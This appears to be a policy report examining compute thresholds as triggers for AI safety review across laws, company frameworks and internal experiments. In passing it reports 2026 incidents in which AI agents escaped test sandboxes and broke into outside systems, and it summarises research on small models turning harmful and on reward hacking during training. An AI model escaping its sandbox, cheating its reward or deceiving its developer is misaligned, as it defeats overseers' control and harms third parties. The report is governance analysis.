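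These runs were small. Zhang and colleagues estimate that one round of the reasoning models' runs took about 750 GPU-hours, which would be at most 8.4 × 10^20 FLOP on A100 chips at peak speed. They tested models of up to 14 billion parameters and write that it is unclear whether larger models carry more risk. Based on the trend across the three Qwen3 sizes, they guess that larger models would not score much lower. The 14-billion-parameter model scored highest under explicit instructions. With background only, the scores show no trend with size, so those scores give little basis for forecasting whether frontier models would score higher or lower.

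### The run's own compute and cumulative compute

The models behind the 2026 incidents had all gone through large-scale training, so a company could apply its threshold to cumulative training compute. A low enough threshold would have flagged the OpenAI and AISI tests, while a threshold on each run's own compute would have missed them all.

Counting cumulative training compute makes sense because the same access is more dangerous when the model is more capable. Agents could escape through the package server only if they could find unknown flaws in it, and a 4-billion-parameter model in the same sandbox would almost certainly not have escaped. A new model with much higher cumulative compute would also have been a good reason for AISI to reconsider open internet access.

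Even a cumulative threshold would need to be set carefully. One of Anthropic's four incidents involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Nesov guesses took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. If so, a cumulative threshold of 10^26 would not have covered that incident. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes only 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP in total, so an experiment like Zhang and colleagues' would fall well below both legal thresholds.

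A bigger problem is that cumulative compute barely distinguishes between experiments inside a frontier company, and lowering the threshold makes this worse. Suppose 9,000 of a company's 10,000 experiments a year use its best models. All 9,000 would go to review, including harmless tests of grammar or arithmetic, so the rule would hardly narrow the search for the few dangerous experiments.

Anthropic narrowed its search for further incidents by looking for signs of internet access. It collected about 481 million transcripts from security tests, other evaluations, reinforcement learning and subagents (agents that another agent directs). A first scan for signs such as web addresses kept 9.2 million, or 1.9 percent. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe. A filter based on cumulative compute would probably have kept most of the 481 million.

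Unlike a reviewer assessing an experiment before it runs, Anthropic already had transcripts to scan and knew what the incidents looked like. The scan could also have missed harm that didn't involve the internet. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four incidents because it left out a set of tests that turned out to have internet access.

Since the incident, OpenAI has required automated monitoring of written reasoning in all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools and involve models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For its Astra models, the rule covers all inference with tools. The rule is based directly on the model's ability, for which cumulative compute is a useful but rough measure, and on its access to tools. It can cover many experiments because software does most of the monitoring. Sending the same experiments to human experts would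 be impractical.

### When a small model's misbehavior is a hazard

Emergent misalignment in a small model is usually a research finding rather than a hazard, because the only result is disturbing text that researchers read. It becomes a hazard if someone releases the model, connects it to tools or uses its output to train another model.

Code that a model runs during training can do immediate damage, even if the model is not very capable. A single command can fill a shared disk or delete a colleague's model. Zhang and colleagues found that several open-source programs for this kind of training have no sandbox, and that some sandboxes allow network access by default.

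The hazard seems smaller than the scores alone would indicate, for two reasons. The researchers wrote the stories to provoke harm, so the scores do not measure how often a small model would behave harmfully in ordinary training. The models were also bad at hiding what they did. In a longer run on one of the scenarios with explicit instructions, the model tended to write purely harmful code that did not solve the problem. This earned less reward, and the share of harmful answers dropped quickly, though not to zero. When the researchers also rewarded the model for following its instructions, the share rose during training.

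A company can deal with most of this hazard by running all model-written code in a sandbox without passwords or network access, whatever the FLOP count. That doesn't require an expert to read each proposal.

The findings matter more for the large runs that follow. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which models became emergently misaligned after learning to cheat for reward in the kind of reinforcement learning companies use in production. If a dataset or scoring rule makes a small model deceptive, the company has used little compute to find a reason to test for deception before using that dataset or rule on a frontier model. Finding no deception in the small model would be weaker evidence, because OpenAI found that its models' ways of cheating became more complex as the models became more capable.

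## How compute thresholds have worked in law

Governments have used FLOP thresholds since October 2023 to decide which models have extra safety duties, so these laws are a practical test of compute as a proxy for risk. The test has been short, since the EU's duties for the largest models began in August 2025 and California's in January 2026. The evidence so far is mostly about which models and incidents were above or below a threshold, and what happened when lawmakers tried to change the number.

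### What each threshold triggers

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The reports had to cover the results of safety tests and the measures that protected the model from theft. The 10^26 threshold was to apply until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, which it was to update regularly. President Trump revoked the order before the department issued a final rule.

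The order's stopgap threshold is still used, although the order is no longer in effect. Three states have put it into law, and a bipartisan draft bill in the House of Representatives also uses it, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | What crossing it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023) | 10^26 | Reports to the federal government on training, security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
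| EU AI Act | 10^25 | A presumption of "systemic risk", which brings duties to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | A public report on each new frontier model, incident reports and whistleblower protections, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | 10^26 | Duties similar to California's | Enacted |
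| Illinois's SB 315 | 10^26 | Duties similar to California's | Enacted |
| Great American AI Act | 10^26 | A federal definition of a frontier model | Discussion draft |

The EU AI Act's compute threshold is meant to identify models whose capabilities match those of the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP qualifies, but a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the leading ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on grounds such as its test results or number of users. In principle, the EU can therefore correct for both models that the threshold wrongly includes and models that it misses. However, the developer has to gather the evidence for a rebuttal, and the Commission has to notice a dangerous model below the threshold before it can designate it.

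California classifies a model as a frontier model based only on whether its training compute exceeds 10^26 operations, regardless of its capabilities. Any developer that has trained or begun to train a frontier model must publish a transparency report and give employees a way to raise safety concerns, according to the National Law Review. It must also report safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If an incident presents an imminent threat, the developer must report it to law enforcement within 24 hours, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill.

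Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines roughly as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Every three months or on another agreed schedule, they must send the emergency office a summary of any assessment of such risk from their internal use of their own models, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. This duty comes closest of any in the table to covering experiments. But the developer writes the assessment, and the summary concerns internal use in general, so the state does not review any particular experiment before it starts.

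### How the laws count fine-tuning and modified models

SB 53 counts compute cumulatively, adding any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification to the original training run. But a company is a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold itself. A startup that fine-tunes someone else's 2 × 10^26 FLOP model therefore has no duties under the law, and the original developer's transparency report describes a model that may since have changed a great deal.

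Under guidelines the European Commission set out in July 2025, a company that modifies another company's model becomes responsible for the result, as its provider, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company doesn't know the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

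The rule's results vary widely across cases from earlier in the report. The table's entry for Cursor's Composer 2.5 is based on the assumptions that the published shares of compute are shares of FLOP and that its starting model, Kimi K2.5, took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Half of that is for Kimi K2, which Moonshot trained on 15.5 trillion tokens with 32 billion active parameters, and the other half is for the step from K2 to K2.5.

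| Modification | Original model's FLOP | One third of that | FLOP added | New provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 4.2 × 10^19 | No |
| Nvidia's reinforcement learning for Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^23 | No |
| Cursor's training of Composer 2.5 | 6 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^25 | Yes |

On these figures, Composer 2.5's cumulative training compute is about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU would presume that the model poses systemic risk, although the model Cursor started from was below the threshold. California would not count Composer 2.5 as a frontier model. The EU's treatment seems right in this case because Cursor did most of the training.

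The one-third rule is much less useful for small modifications. Fine-tuning that makes a model broadly malicious, or restores knowledge its developer had filtered out, falls short of one-third of the original training compute by a factor of thousands or more. The rule is a fair way to decide who should do the paperwork for a modified model, but it gives almost no information about whether the modification was dangerous.

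Other lawmakers considered and abandoned rules for modified models. California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million in compute for models made by fine-tuning a covered model. New York's RAISE Act originally covered models distilled from a frontier model and had a $100 million minimum for compute costs. The March 2026 amendments removed both provisions in favor of California's wording. Removing the cost minimum widened the law a little, since a run of 10^26 FLOP costs less than $100 million. Removing the distillation provision narrowed it, because the law no longer covers small distilled models that have much of a frontier model's ability.

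### How many models cross

As training runs grow, more harmless models cross a fixed threshold and need reviews. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated how many models would cross each threshold. They projected the total compute used for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year, and assumed that 30 to 40 percent of it would go into training released models. They then divided that amount among models of different sizes in the proportions they found for 2017 to 2023.

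| Released models | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Outside estimates, April 2025 | About 30 | 2 |
| Median forecast, end of 2028 | 165 | 81 |
| 90 percent interval, end of 2028 | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 |

A simplified version of their method shows where the growth comes from. In their data, models that are ten times as large receive, as a group, about ten times as much compute. Each tenfold band of model sizes therefore holds about the same number of models. If the largest run takes a share s of the year's training compute, the number of new models in each band is roughly

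N = 2.3 / s

where 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10. Kumar and Manning let s vary between 5 and 50 percent. At 16 percent, near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, N is about 14. With the largest runs near 10^27 FLOP, one band lies above 10^26 and two lie above 10^25, which means about 14 new models a year over California's threshold and 29 over the EU's. Each time the largest run grows tenfold, which takes about 20 months at fourfold a year, another band rises above both thresholds and adds 14 more models to the yearly total.

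The forecast for 10^26 agrees with Epoch AI's projection of roughly 30 notable models by 2027, since steady growth from 2 models to 81 would reach about 30 at the end of that year. This is weak confirmation, because Kumar and Manning built their forecast on Epoch AI's database. Nobody outside the companies has an exact count of the models now above 10^26. McCandlish disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less compute than that, which suggests outsiders have been placing too many models above the threshold.

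The number of models with legal duties could be higher or lower than these totals. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU doesn't regulate models available only elsewhere, such as in China, and that image and video generators may not count as general-purpose AI. But their data cover only notable models and leave out companies that become responsible for a model by modifying it.

Reading notifications about even 300 models would not be much work for regulators. The burden is heavier on a regulator who has to check safety tests, and on a developer whose model is far behind the leaders. The EU's rebuttal process lets that developer seek relief by producing evidence. California offers relief mainly through its revenue condition, which depends on the size of the company, so a large company's weakest model above 10^26 is treated the same as its strongest.

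### A threshold that moves with the largest run

Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far. They forecast a median of 14 to 16 models a year above it from 2025 to 2028, with a 90 percent interval of 6 to 35. In the simplified formula, the number stays level because such a threshold always has exactly one band above it, so the result does not depend on the size of the largest run.

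Tying the threshold to the largest training compute totals would keep a regulator's workload predictable. But AI companies keep their totals secret, so a developer couldn't work out the threshold unless a regulator collected the figures and published the largest.

The more serious problem is that the threshold would rise while the compute needed for a given capability fell. Suppose the largest run is 10^27 FLOP today and the threshold is 10^26. If the largest run grew fourfold a year, the threshold would be 1.6 × 10^27 in two years. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, a developer could then match today's 10^26 model with about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the new threshold. Even if today's 10^26 model is dangerous enough to need a review, an equally capable model two years later would not trigger one.

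### What the thresholds have missed

California's lawmakers recognized that a compute threshold could miss dangerous models. In a finding in *California SB 53* (2025), they concede that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier, partly because he thought focusing on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned from advisers after the veto, was less critical of compute. It accepted compute as an "initial filter to cheaply screen for entities that may warrant greater scrutiny", as quoted in *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*. But it favored giving more weight to early risk evaluations and assessments of a model's effects.

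In 2026, the important models that the threshold missed came from the largest companies. SB 53 requires transparency reports only for frontier models, so a company doesn't have to publish one for a new model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold. This holds even if the company has a stronger model above the threshold, or if the new model is the best in the world at some tasks. According to McCandlish, most of Anthropic's releases this year were below the threshold. A company may still publish the same information voluntarily.

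SB 53 also makes it hard to tell whether its threshold misses risky models. Developers must report critical safety incidents that involve their frontier models, but they don't have to report accidents with models below 10^26 operations. From January 2027, the emergency office must publish a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed. That report may show how often frontier models cause incidents, but not whether smaller models cause more. Legislators would need that comparison to judge the threshold.

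SB 53's FLOP threshold probably covered the right companies in the security incidents of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic are both large enough for the law's heavier duties, and each has very likely trained at least one model above 10^26 FLOP. Their agents still broke into other people's systems. The law's definition of an incident may also have been too narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and began in a security test. The UK AI Security Institute's test was further from the law's reach, since SB 53 regulates developers and the institute is a government evaluator.

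OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). In November, the state published recommendations from a four-person expert panel. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) attributes them to dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited flaws on outside platforms. The announcement doesn't sort these incidents by training compute, and its listed remedies include no new FLOP threshold.

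The panel's main remedies do not depend on a compute threshold. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would check models throughout training, development and release. Officials could order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), the panel would also cut the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 48 hours and have the state license auditors. Companies would have to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. This last proposal is still based on compute, but it covers all of a company's research, including the small runs and agent tests that a per-model threshold leaves out.

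Applying standards to every developer avoids missing risky models but creates more needless work, unless the standards are light for small models. California has not yet settled how light they should be. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists which companies to cover among the main decisions the state faces in carrying out SB 53.

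### The dispute over 10^25

Since June 2026, Anthropic has argued that safety law should cover large developers' models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, renewed the call for federal legislation in November, and David Sacks replied on November 30. According to EconoTimes, Sacks argued that this threshold is so far below the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train the leading models that it would also cover developers of less capable systems. He argued that the rules would favor established companies, because rich companies could absorb the expense more easily than small firms and independent developers.

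The proposal's limit to large developers answers much of Sacks's objection. If the law defined "large" as SB 53 does, a startup with $50 million in revenue could train a 10^25 FLOP model for about $7 million without taking on the main duties. The most affected companies, including Anthropic, would be those with over $500 million in revenue and models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The objection would be stronger against a bill that applied the same duties to everyone above 10^25 FLOP or set a much lower bar for "large".

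A revenue threshold exempts a new company that has raised billions of dollars but has nothing yet to sell, even though it could train a model as dangerous as any other company's. How a law defines company size therefore affects both how well it spares small firms and how many dangerous models it covers. A threshold based on compute spending would fit better, because a company can't train a very large model without paying for the chips.

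Sacks also uses compute to measure capability when he treats a model trained with a hundredth of the leaders' compute as less capable. That holds for models trained with similar methods in the same month. It is doubtful for the range Anthropic wants to add, since some Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP advanced the frontier when they came out. The evidence on this point favors Anthropic, though it comes from Anthropic itself.

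The lower threshold would add about 14 models a year worldwide by the simplified formula, and possibly more, because Kumar and Manning's data undercount models far below the frontier. The size limit would remove some of these. Adding so few models seems worthwhile, since models in this range are known to include some of the strongest. But better algorithms would eliminate the benefit in about two years at the slow rate of progress described earlier, and in less than seven months at the fast rate.

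### Changing a number in a statute

A threshold that becomes outdated this quickly needs regular updating, and legislators have repeatedly removed the power to update it. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year from 2027. The July 2025 version of SB 53 let the attorney general revise the definition of a large developer through rulemaking, so that the law could keep up with technology, according to a California Assembly analysis. Legislators had removed that power by September. A later Assembly analysis lists changes that sponsors made to answer the bill's opponents, including a higher revenue threshold and the removal of an independent audit requirement.

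California's Department of Technology must assess SB 53's definitions each year and recommend changes, with the first report due by January 1, 2027. Any change, including one to the compute threshold, requires the legislature to pass a bill.

The European Commission has a much stronger power, because it can amend the threshold by a delegated act. Such an act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object, and the AI Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to adopt one. The threshold was still 10^25 in August 2026, two years after the Act entered into force. Over that period, better algorithms were a reason to lower it and the growth of the largest training runs was a reason to raise it, so leaving it alone may be the easiest course.

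The American threshold has become even harder to change because lawmakers have copied it. New York dropped its own rules to match California's, Illinois matched them from the start, and the House draft would extend the definition to the whole country. Companies benefit from having a single definition, which they would lose if one state changed its threshold alone.

At the federal level, by contrast, Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, tells agencies to work with companies on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* describes an officially voluntary testing scheme with classified rules. The policy analyst Dean Ball guessed, half jokingly, that officials were classifying the benchmarking process to hide that they would never agree on a better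 threshold than 10^26 FLOP. Agreeing on a replacement is difficult because it has to be measurable before training, hard to game and acceptable to companies with very different models.

Lawmakers have been quicker to reconsider developers' duties than compute thresholds. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the three states' emphasis on transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The same reasoning counts against setting a detailed compute threshold. A statute could schedule changes to the threshold, for example by dividing it by three each year unless an agency sets another figure. After three years, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would fall to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which a developer could reach for less than $3 million, so the law would also need to exempt firms below a certain size. Current thresholds become weaker when governments do nothing, whereas a scheduled threshold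 would stay roughly in step with better algorithms without further action.

California has the next opportunity to act. Its legislature returns on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with it on the panel's recommendations from January (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). The state Department of Technology's first report on SB 53's definitions is due in the same weeks. In Congress, a revised FRONTIER Act would set a national minimum for AI rules and add a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself.

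## Compute triggers inside AI companies

AI companies can change their own safety policies without waiting for a legislature, and they have used compute triggers for about as long as governments have. Their early policies required new tests once effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) had grown by a certain multiple since the company's last tested model, rather than at a fixed number of FLOP. Unlike a fixed threshold in a statute, this kind of trigger adjusts as training runs grow and algorithms improve.

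### Testing at every multiple

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. That December, OpenAI (2023) promised in the first version of its Preparedness Framework to test again whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for new tests after every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

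These rules were meant to give a company time to act. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who worked with METR on the original idea, lists getting developers to work urgently on protections as one goal. If a policy calls a capability unsafe without a certain protection, the company has a reason to build the protection early. That works only if the tests come before the capability does, so Anthropic's 2023 policy also asked for a safety buffer. A model passed if it seemed that even six times as much effective compute would not give it the dangerous capability. The next tests came at four times as much, which left some room for error.

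How often such a trigger fires depends on the pace of progress. The table assumes that the compute used in a company's largest runs grows fourfold a year, and it uses the slow and fast estimates of algorithmic progress given earlier.

| Policy | Rise in effective compute that triggers tests | Time between tests if algorithms improve 3× a year | Time between tests if algorithms improve 60× a year |
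|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | More than 2× | 3.3 months | 1.5 months |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4× | 6.7 months | 3.0 months |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6× | 8.7 months | 3.9 months |

At the slow rate, the three-month rule would have required new tests before Anthropic's compute trigger did. At the fast rate, the compute trigger alone would have required tests every three months, a pace Anthropic had already found too quick. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its changelog that the company lengthened the calendar interval to six months in October 2024 because three months left teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods. Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but dropped the 6× buffer, reasoning that nobody could yet say confidently how big a buffer should be.

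OpenAI's o1 shows how hard it is to use effective compute as a trigger. Its reasoning training probably added less than 10 percent to the compute of the model it started from, too little to set off a trigger based on raw FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that the gain from this training was equivalent to about 9 times the pretraining compute, which would have set off all three companies' triggers. But Epoch AI based that estimate on o1's test scores, so a company could not have used it to decide when to start testing the model.

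### What the frameworks rely on now

Anthropic's fourfold trigger lasted until the company rewrote its policy in February 2026. The version in force since July requires a risk report every three to six months, regardless of how much compute the company has used. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. If a model is used only inside the company, Anthropic must publish the analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The risk reports must cover any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research, so in this one case how Anthropic uses a model is enough to require a review.

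The changelog describes the February version as a comprehensive rewrite but does not explain why Anthropic removed the compute trigger. The reasons may be similar to those for its other changes. Anthropic had found that detailed testing rules become outdated as research advances, and that a list of required controls written years ahead is too rigid. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow, but notes that the new reports still depend largely on Anthropic's own account.

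Effective compute could grow about 3.5-fold in the six months between two reports at the slow rate of progress, and about 15-fold at the fast one. The old policy would have required tests at least once during a 15-fold rise. A drawback of the change is that such a rise now requires an extra analysis only if Anthropic decides that a new model is different enough.

Anthropic's policy still uses effective compute to explain what it means for AI research to speed up. Its threshold for automated research is met if AI could replace Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress has doubled and AI is plausibly the reason. In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double that pace, a company would make two years of progress in one, and effective compute would grow 81-fold.

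METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has since said it meets its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

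OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May to explain how the company's practices fit the rules in California and the EU, uses the compute thresholds in the law. The older *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI still calls the foundation of its approach, does not depend on those thresholds. Its April 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) concentrates on three areas of capability, including biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind (2025) also organizes its framework around critical capability levels, meaning abilities that could do severe harm without protections. In April 2026, it added a new set of tracked capability levels in some fields.

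Most of the industry has made the same choice. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that capability thresholds had become the most common kind in company frameworks, and that compute thresholds are at best an initial filter. The Forum favors capability thresholds because capabilities are more closely tied to harm than compute is, and easier to measure than risk. But these frameworks mainly apply to models rather than individual experiments. A company that runs 10,000 experiments a year and reports as often as Anthropic would run between 2,500 and 5,000 of them between regular reports, and an agent can do damage in a few days. Companies therefore need other controls for experiments that are under way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers a review process before internal deployment, as well as monitoring and sandboxing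 during training and evaluations.

### Delaying one large run

Anthropic recently delayed training based on its scale, though without giving a FLOP figure. On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident prompted the delay, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic wanted time to protect the new model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, or how well its behavior matches what people intend. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Smaller-scale research continued.

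For preventing theft, scale is a sensible place to draw the line, because a small architecture test produces nothing worth stealing.

The same line does much less to slow the arrival of dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, put the 42-day wait into its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the wait delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group considers a slight underestimate. That delay is about 6 percent of the length of the wait. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both claims can be true, since Anthropic could lose much of its lead over competitors while the date when somebody builds a dangerous system barely changes.

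A comparison in the same post suggests that the timing of one large run matters less than what researchers do in the meantime. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Lifland's group estimates that if the company did this throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The comparison isn't quite even, because the waiting period would apply to every such model, while the pretraining delay happens once. But the waiting period affects capabilities research of every size, including small runs that the pretraining delay doesn't affect. The estimates are also very uncertain, and the group wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does.

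A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had merely finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. This is possible, since Anthropic already had an unreleased model in November that scored higher than any it had released. But another commenter pointed out that Anthropic was making other costly changes at the same time, and Constantin reports that more than 100 technical staff are moving to alignment, security and safeguards work. Outsiders cannot tell how Anthropic is using the chips it had meant for the delayed run. If it is using them for experiments, the delay has moved compute from work that gets a great deal of scrutiny to work that gets much less.

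The estimated effect is small partly because so much research would continue. On Denain and Wu's figures for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, a rule that stopped only the final training runs of released models would have left between 77 and 90 percent of spending on research compute untouched. Some of that spending went to large models that the companies never released. No comparable figures exist for Anthropic, and the share may have changed since 2024 as reinforcement learning has grown.

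### Logging every workload

Dean and Larsen propose a workload log that would let outsiders check whether companies are keeping a promise to slow down. Much of the log would also help a reviewer sort experiments.

A company would record every job in one database. The entry for a research job would list the chip-hours, owner, code and datasets, and would link to any agent that started the job and any jobs or agents that the job started. For inference, the company would record the model, the account and the number of tokens. It would also keep the transcript, unless an agreement with the customer forbids this.

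The company then converts the chip-hours to a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and sorts the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that don't. AI does part of the sorting and people do the rest. Any job with some benefit to capabilities counts as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the totals every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 of the projects not counted as capabilities work, picked at random in proportion to the compute they used. An outside auditor would check the result. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat, for example by renting chips elsewhere or mislabeling capabilities work, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent.

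One example, whose figures are illustrative rather than measured at any company, gives 64 percent of a company's compute to capabilities research, 19 percent to serving customers and 4 percent to research with little effect on capabilities. If these figures were typical, and a tenth of the capabilities research compute went to final training runs, those runs would use about 6 percent of the company's compute.

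Software could also use the links between jobs to detect a long run split into many short ones, by adding up the compute used by all the jobs that one agent started.

The log would still need changes before a company could use it to choose experiments for review. Research entries have no field for the model that a run starts from, so a reviewer would have to work out cumulative compute from the code. No field records whether a job can reach the internet or which passwords it holds, although these mattered most in the incidents of 2026. Sampling projects in proportion to their compute also works better for auditing totals than for finding dangerous experiments. If a company uses 10^27 FLOP a year and auditors sample 30 projects from a pool that accounts for 4 percent of it, a run of 10^21 FLOP in that pool would have about a 1 in 1,300 chance of being picked.

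Anthropic's plan is closer to what a safety reviewer needs. Its policy includes a goal of "eyes on everything" for when AI can dramatically speed up research, a threshold it now says it has reached. Anthropic intends to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats, suspicious behavior by people or models, and training data that conflict with the principles it wants Claude to follow.

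Other proposals would regulate the totals directly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that the government could require companies to spend at least 70 percent of their compute on serving customers and at least 25 percent on safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. They call such limits imperfect proxies for risk and would prefer a cap on risk itself, judged by independent assessors, if a workable one can be designed. A limit on a company's total compute covers small experiments, because its experiments must all share the same limited compute, but it doesn't help identify which ones to examine.

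### Five experiments under three rules

The choice of rule affects the reviews. In a hypothetical case, a company plans five experiments in the same week, and its frontier model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train.

The architecture test trains a new design from scratch on ordinary web text, with no tools. The reinforcement learning run gives the frontier model tasks on the open internet. The pretraining run repeats an earlier run with the same recipe, size, data and security. The company has already tested the result of that earlier run. The genome model trains on virus genomes, including those of some viruses that infect people. In the last experiment, several thousand copies of the frontier model work together on a software project, using a shared login to the company's servers.

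| Experiment | FLOP of the run itself | Cumulative FLOP | Sensitive data | Risky tools or access | Needs an expert review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture test | 10^22 | 10^22 | No | No | No |
| Reinforcement learning run | 10^21 | 2 × 10^26 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pretraining run | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | No | No | No |
| Genome model | 10^23 | 10^23 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Team of agents | 0 | 2 × 10^26 | No | Yes | Yes |

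The last column is a judgment about whether an expert reviewing the plan would probably change something. The company could apply a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to each run's compute or to cumulative compute. It could also use the cumulative threshold and ask each experiment's owner about data, tools and access, then review any experiment that crosses the threshold or has a worrying answer.

| Rule | Sent to review | Misses | Needless reviews |
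|---|---|---|---|
| Own FLOP above 10^25 | Pretraining run | 3 | 1 |
| Cumulative FLOP above 10^25 | Reinforcement learning run, pretraining run, team of agents | 1 | 1 |
| Cumulative FLOP above 10^25, or a worrying answer | Reinforcement learning run, pretraining run, genome model, team of agents | 0 | 1 |

If the rule counts only each experiment's own FLOP, the only experiment that gets reviewed is one that doesn't need it. Lowering the threshold to 10^21 FLOP would not fix this. It would catch the reinforcement learning run and the genome model, but it would also send the architecture test to review and still miss the agents, which do no training. Counting the agents' inference wouldn't help much either, because a search as large as the one on Navier–Stokes, at roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, is far below 10^25.

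Cumulative compute does much better because two of the three risky experiments use the frontier model. It misses the third, the genome model. A cumulative threshold of 10^23 FLOP would catch that too and match the rule with the questions, but only because the genome model in this example happens to use more compute than the architecture test. The DNA model Evo 1 took about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, nearly the same as the architecture test, and a threshold low enough to catch a viral model of that size would also catch many ordinary tests.

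In these five cases, the questions alone would have been enough to identify all three risky experiments without flagging the other two. The FLOP threshold only added a needless review. This result depends on the pretraining run following a known recipe. If it were instead the company's largest run ever, nobody could be sure what the finished model would be able to do. Its data would look ordinary and it would have no tools during training, so the questions would not flag it, and only the FLOP threshold would trigger a review.

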